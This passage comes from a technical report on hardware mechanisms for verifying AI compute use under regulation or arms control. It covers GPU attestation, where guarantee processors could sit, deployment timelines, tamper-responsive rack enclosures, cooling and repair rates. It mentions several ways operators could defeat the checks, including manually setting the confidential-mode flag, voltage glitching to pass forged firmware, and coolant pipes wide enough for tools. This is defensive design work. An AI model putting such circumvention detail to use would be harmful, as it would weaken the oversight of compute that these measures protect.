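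Attestation could provide good evidence about a particular job. A developer could show, for instance, that it had tested a model with an agreed set of questions. Proving that no other job ran is much harder, because the operator can shut down the virtual machine, reset the GPU, switch confidential computing off and run whatever it likes. An inspector would need an unbroken record for every GPU, including the ones the operator says were switched off, because logs from before and after a gap don't show what ran during it.

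Attestation also doesn't stop unapproved software from running. Nvidia's driver refuses work in confidential mode until someone sets a "ready" flag, but according to the release notes, users can set the flag manually. Enforcement comes from whoever holds the secrets. For example, a company that sends encrypted weights to a data center abroad can withhold the decryption key until the machine passes attestation. OPAQUE's scheme for tying weights to approved hardware works this way. This approach doesn't restrict a developer that trained its own model and already has the weights in plaintext.

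### Who vouches for the hardware

The chain of certificates ends with Nvidia. Nvidia signs the firmware and the certificates that identify its GPUs, supplies the reference values for the measurements, and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. A verifier can use cached results or work offline, so it doesn't have to contact Nvidia each time, but it must still trust that Nvidia has kept its signing keys safe and has not certified a device that reports false measurements.

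On an HGX server, Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU. On Vera Rubin, Nvidia makes the CPU, the GPU and the network cards, so one company vouches for the whole rack. A bank that rents GPUs may accept this, but a state that suspects the US government can pressure Nvidia probably would not. Neither Nvidia nor the US government could easily prove that no such pressure exists.

Little about the design is public, so outsiders have limited means to check it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two on-die controllers signs the H100's reports, because an Nvidia talk and the company's patents give conflicting accounts. They consider the difference harmless, since both controllers are inside the trusted area. When they read the GPU's 4.2 million control register addresses with confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned values other than zero or an error. Nvidia has not published what most of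 its registers do. Gu and colleagues also could not verify how the closed CUDA software protects kernel code and weights in transit, and offered an informed guess.

The problem extends beyond Nvidia. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 51 designs for protected environments on accelerators, including the H100's. They found that most lack features needed to ensure correct attestation, and many can't withstand physical attacks because they don't encrypt memory. Only 12 of the 51 have public source code.

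Attackers with physical access have defeated such environments. Cloud customers can partly rely on guards, cameras and the provider's reputation to prevent this, but under an arms control agreement, the suspected cheater may own the building and have years to work on the machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the mode's protections. An inspector who relied on attestation would still need a secure enclosure around the hardware.

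## Placing the processor inside the package or around the tray

A guarantee processor could also sit inside the accelerator's package, where traffic from the CPU, the other GPUs and the memory comes together. Or it could sit at the wall of a sealed tray or rack, where ordinary network cables come out.

### Controllers already on the die

An Nvidia GPU contains many small processors besides those that do the AI arithmetic. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Shipping Around One Billion RISC-V Cores In Their 2024 Products* reports that each modern Nvidia chip has 30 to 40 different RISC-V designs. They handle tasks such as power management and security. Perhaps the most important is the GPU System Processor (GSP). It first appeared in the Turing generation, two generations before Hopper, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024*.

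RISC-V International says the GSP has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. The driver on the CPU sends high-level requests to the GSP, which translates them into changes to the GPU's control registers. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* documentation says that the firmware comes with the driver and that supported GPUs use it by default.

With different firmware, the GSP could probably read any part of HBM, log which programs reserve memory and block the setup of a command queue for an unapproved program. NVLink-C2C would not prevent this, because the GSP is on the GPU's side of the link. But ordinary kernel launches probably bypass the GSP, since programs write them straight into a queue that the GPU reads. The GSP would then have to look for kernels in memory, and it is far too small to recompute a useful sample of the GPU's work.

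Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler use of firmware, in which the GPU would stop working unless its operator regularly loaded a new license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Before issuing a license, the manufacturer or regulator could ask for evidence of how the GPU had been used. The operator could load the license from a USB stick, so the GPU would not need an internet connection. Unlike new silicon, a firmware update could reach GPUs already in data centers.

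Outsiders would find the result hard to audit. The threedots.ovh blog post *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) described the firmware as a 34 MB file of machine code without the function names that help people read it. Nvidia could show inspectors the source code and let them confirm that it compiles to the same file, but the hardware would still be closed. An attacker with physical access to the GPU might also replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage while it checks Nvidia's signature, which can make some chips accept an invalid one.

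### A new block or a separate chiplet

Nvidia could instead build a guarantee processor into the GPU die, directly behind the unit that fetches commands. Every kernel launch would pass through it, whether the command came over NVLink-C2C, over PCIe or from HBM. The processor could compare each launch with the developer's declaration and hold back any that didn't match. Coherent designs remove the single path for commands over the host link, and this placement would restore one inside the GPU. A second connection, to the memory controllers, would let the processor read weights. If it had the computing power of one of Blackwell's 192 compute units, it might take up about as much silicon as one, or 0.5 percent of their total area.

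An on-die block also helps with supply-chain security. Every chip made from the same mask contains the secure processor, so nobody can divert chips before it is added. To alter its signals, an attacker would need equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire circuits on a chip.

Petrie and Aarne suggest auditing the block by publishing its design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. A block that passed could still receive false inputs from the proprietary circuits around it, so inspectors would have to trace its wires well beyond its edges. Spreading the processor throughout the GPU would make it harder to disable, but also harder to audit and to reuse in other chips.

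A chiplet, a small separate die in the same package, would be easier to audit. Another company could design and manufacture it using an older process whose larger circuits are easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne also propose using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, so that one chip with a backdoor could not decide the outcome.

The wires between chiplets are more exposed than wires within a die. Amrouch, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing European Semiconductor and Chiplet Innovation Through the Bavarian Chip Design Center*, warn that attackers can probe or tamper with them. Their project connects two small chiplets, each with a RISC-V core and AI accelerators, over an encrypted link. They plan to send the design to the factory in the second quarter of 2027 and start assembling the system in early 2028. Since this is a low-power demonstrator,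 a chiplet for a data center GPU would probably take at least as long to develop.

A chiplet's link to the GPU determines whether the chiplet can block anything. UCIe, the main industry standard for connecting chiplets, starts at eight lanes of 4 Gb/s, or 4 GB/s. That is enough to carry records of kernel launches and samples of memory, but it is less than 1 percent of what NVLink-C2C carries in one direction. An interlock would need far more bandwidth, because Nvidia would have to route the GPU's incoming data through the chiplet. Nvidia would also have to design the GPU not to start without the chiplet, or someone could assemble packages that leave it out.

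### The base of a memory stack

Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a layer of logic that connects the memory to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne report that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add computing ability to HBM so that some calculations can happen without moving data out of the memory. A guarantee processor could use the same idea. It would depend mainly on a memory maker, although Nvidia or AMD would still have to buy the modified stacks. Since all leading accelerators use HBM, the design should transfer between them fairly easily.

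The base die is well suited to taking snapshots. Processors in the base dies of all the H100's memory stacks could read its 80 GB in about 27 milliseconds at 3 TB/s if the GPU paused, compared with at least 1.25 seconds over PCIe. The processors could also recompute a sample of the GPU's results.

But each processor could read only its own stack. Accelerators normally spread neighboring addresses over several stacks, so the processors would have to combine their fragments to reconstruct a matrix. They would also need information from the driver or page table to distinguish code from weights. To stop a job, they could withhold data or return errors, which would probably crash the whole GPU.

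On a superchip, a processor in the HBM would miss any weights that the GPU reads directly from the CPU's memory, as it does under DAK. This gap is much smaller on the MI300A, although the processor would still miss some repeated reads served from the chip's caches.

### The I/O die of the MI300A

The MI300A's I/O dies may be the best place to observe traffic in any current coherent design. A guarantee processor connected to the Coherent Masters, which handle memory requests from the CPU and GPU dies, could identify which die sent a request and block that die's access to a range of addresses. It could also cover traffic from the network and the other APUs.

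One processor in the I/O die beneath the CPU dies could log everything the CPU writes for the GPU. The load would be manageable, since the CPU reached at most 208 GB/s in tests by Wahlgren and colleagues. The GPU dies produce far more traffic, so the processors in their I/O dies would have to sample it.

Only AMD could build this version, and it does not appear to have published a similar design. Outsiders would find the processor as hard to audit as any other block on a closed die. AMD could reuse the design in the I/O dies of its later GPUs, but those GPUs connect to separate CPUs, so the processor would no longer cover what the CPU does.

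### How long new silicon would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counted from the day manufacturers start working on them. They add two periods:

| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Add the processor to all leading designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Replace older accelerators | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
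| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

They call the first row a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but according to some sources, a major change takes three years from design to rollout.

The second row is based on estimates of installed Nvidia computing power by the research institute Epoch AI. For example, the Volta generation's successor, Ampere, entered the data in the second quarter of 2020. Volta's share of the total had fallen to 11 percent by early 2023, 2.75 years later, and to 4 percent by early 2024, 3.75 years later.

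Newer sales figures give a similar answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that continues and every chip sold after a certain date has a guarantee processor, the older chips' share of the total after t years is

2.5^(−t).

By this calculation, the older chips' share falls to 8 percent after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9. Sales growth affects that share more than how often Nvidia releases a new generation. If sales grew only 1.5-fold per year, the share would take about six years to fall to 8 percent.

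Sales of Nvidia's Hopper took off in 2023 and sales of Blackwell in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Vera Rubin NVL72 shipments began in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026). The gap between generations has shrunk from about two years to about a year and a half. If a major change takes three years, a processor proposed now would miss at least the next generation, because Nvidia must already be designing it. The low estimate of one year looks plausible only for a small change to existing controllers.

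Schedules can also slip. Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Nvidia did not address rumors that its larger Kyber racks would be delayed from 2027 to 2028. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the full estimate would run from about September 2030 to November 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which is no longer possible with new silicon.

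The estimate also assumes that every leading manufacturer takes part. Epoch AI estimates that the Google-designed AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s, so an agreement covering only Nvidia would leave out a large and growing part of the market.

Older chips also remain useful after they have become a small share of all AI chips. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper GPUs agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. A group of 10,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Those 10,000 chips are less than 0.1 percent of the world total, so inspectors would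 have to keep track of old GPUs for many years.

### Sealing a tray or a rack

A secure enclosure can go around an existing chip, tray or rack, and Petrie and Aarne give an entire data center as the extreme case. They expect larger enclosures to be faster to develop because they don't have to fit a particular chip closely. NVL72 racks also follow an open standard for their dimensions.

The simplest enclosures are tamper-evident. They could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as inspectors of nuclear material do. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and that they could be deployed in one to three years. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but opening a large share of a data center's racks without leaving a trace would be much harder than opening one.

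A tamper-responsive enclosure has to notice the attack while it is happening. A fine mesh of conductors in the wall changes its electrical resistance or capacitance when someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can check for radiation, lasers and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. The response can erase the keys or destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy it:

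- Capacitors discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. This needs no change to the accelerator die, so it suits existing GPUs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, disable circuits throughout the chip. The manufacturer has to design them in.
- A small electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

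The wall can also supply the key. A physically unclonable function derives a secret from tiny irregularities in a material, such as variations in the mesh's electrical properties, so damage to the wall changes the key. This needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

Secure enclosures already exist for small devices. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

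False alarms become expensive when one enclosure holds 72 GPUs. An attacker who could trigger the alarms remotely might destroy a country's accelerators at once. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the tamper sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger them remotely.

### The interlock at the wall

On a sealed rack, the guarantee processors could sit in the network cards, but Petrie and Aarne also mention a separate relay or switch. An outside company could build one for standard network cables without access to Nvidia's chip designs. The device would sit just inside the rack's wall, and the storage and management cables would have to pass through a similar one.

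A sealed tray is harder to monitor because NVLink crosses its wall too. Petrie and Aarne's method for forming an encrypted cluster could restrict that traffic without inspecting all of it:

1. The operator declares which trays will exchange data.
2. Each tray's guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners, or asks an outside authority for permission and the keys.
3. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends it to each partner, encrypted with that partner's public key.
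4. The partners load the session key into their encryption hardware. Other machines receive only ciphertext.

On Vera Rubin, the GPUs' own NVLink encryption could handle the last step, but Nvidia would have to let the guarantee processor choose the keys and make the GPUs reject unencrypted data. A sealed rack avoids the need for these changes because NVLink stays inside the rack.

### Getting the heat out

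A cryptographic module produces little heat, but a B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 W. For a chip-sized enclosure, the heat could pass through a thin metal wall. Petrie and colleagues calculated the temperature difference across 2 cm of copper for a 700 W chip with an area of 820 mm²:

700 ÷ (820 × 10⁻⁶) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 43 °C.

Here 401 is copper's thermal conductivity in watts per meter-kelvin. With the outside of the copper at 20 °C, the chip would be at about 63 °C, which is acceptable. A wall with a layer of sensors would conduct heat less well, so it would have to be thinner.

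A rack needs a different solution. Air-cooled machines need openings, which designers could fill with metallized foam that lets air through but blocks a straight path for tools. In liquid-cooled racks such as the NVL72, the coolant pipes can pass through the wall. Removing all of a GB300 rack's 142 kW with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 3.4 liters per second. At 2 meters per second, that flow needs a pipe nearly 5 cm wide, which is large enough for an attacker to insert a tool. Designers could put a barrier in the pipe, or keep a closed loop of coolant inside and transfer its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall. The heat exchanger avoids an opening for the coolant but makes the GPUs run somewhat warmer.

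### When something breaks inside

Maintenance may be a bigger obstacle than heat. Petrie and colleagues say that GPUs frequently fail, but they don't give a rate. Suppose each superchip has a probability p of a fault within a year that someone can repair only by opening the enclosure, and that faults are independent. The chance that an enclosure with n superchips needs opening at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

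| One superchip | Tray with 2 | Rack with 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 30% |
| 2% | 4% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 84% |
| 10% | 19% | 98% |

The real figures for a rack would be higher, because cables, pumps and switches also fail.

Smaller enclosures don't reduce the number of repairs, but each repair exposes less equipment. Nvidia considers 16,000 Rubin GPUs, or 8,000 superchips, necessary for a very large training run. At a fault rate of 5 percent a year, these superchips would have 400 faults, or more than one a day. If staff repaired each fault separately, the average GPU's enclosure would be opened 1.8 times a year with sealed racks, but only once in ten years with sealed trays. Staff could also replace a faulty tray with another sealed one and repair the original when an inspector is present.

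Petrie and Aarne's other answer is spare capacity, which solid-state drives also use to cope with worn-out memory. The operator leaves broken superchips in place and opens the rack only when too few still work. If 5 percent of superchips fail each year, a rack that can do without 4 of its 36 has a 3 percent chance of needing to be opened in the first year, compared with 84 percent for a rack that needs all 36. To keep the chance that low over four years, the rack would have to tolerate 11 failures, almost a third of its superchips.

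The loss is smaller than that suggests, because the operator can use the spare superchips until others fail. On average, about 10 percent of the rack would be out of service over the four years. That is still above Petrie and Aarne's 5 percent limit for regulation, but below their 20 percent limit for cases with strong political support. Spare capacity works fairly well in an NVL72 because all the GPUs connect through central switches. In Google's grid networks, data travels from chip to chip, so one failure can disrupt other chips' routes.

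### Choosing between inward and outward

A secure processor behind the GPU's command unit could stop a forbidden model before its first kernel runs, while one at the edge of the rack could detect only that encrypted weights had arrived some time earlier. The position behind the command unit is therefore much better for enforcing a ban on running or fine-tuning particular models. A processor at the rack's edge is probably good enough if the goal is to cap training runs that need hundreds of racks.

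A regulator that already trusts Nvidia could start with GSP firmware, which is cheaper than new chips or sealed racks. Rival states have more reason to put the guarantee processor at the enclosure wall, where each side can inspect it without relying on Nvidia's designs. Petrie and Aarne think a retrofitted system could reach data centers in two to four years if integration is straightforward. The operator would have to accept limits on repairs, and inspectors would need regular access to the building.

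The two approaches work together. A sealed rack would also protect the on-die controllers, because it makes it harder to bring probes or voltage-glitching equipment to the GPUs. Those controllers could report kernel launches or memory samples to the processor at the wall, which could check the reports against network traffic and power use. False reports from Nvidia's firmware would then have to match measurements that Nvidia doesn't control. This check would be weak for a small job inside one rack, which might leave little trace in network traffic or power use.
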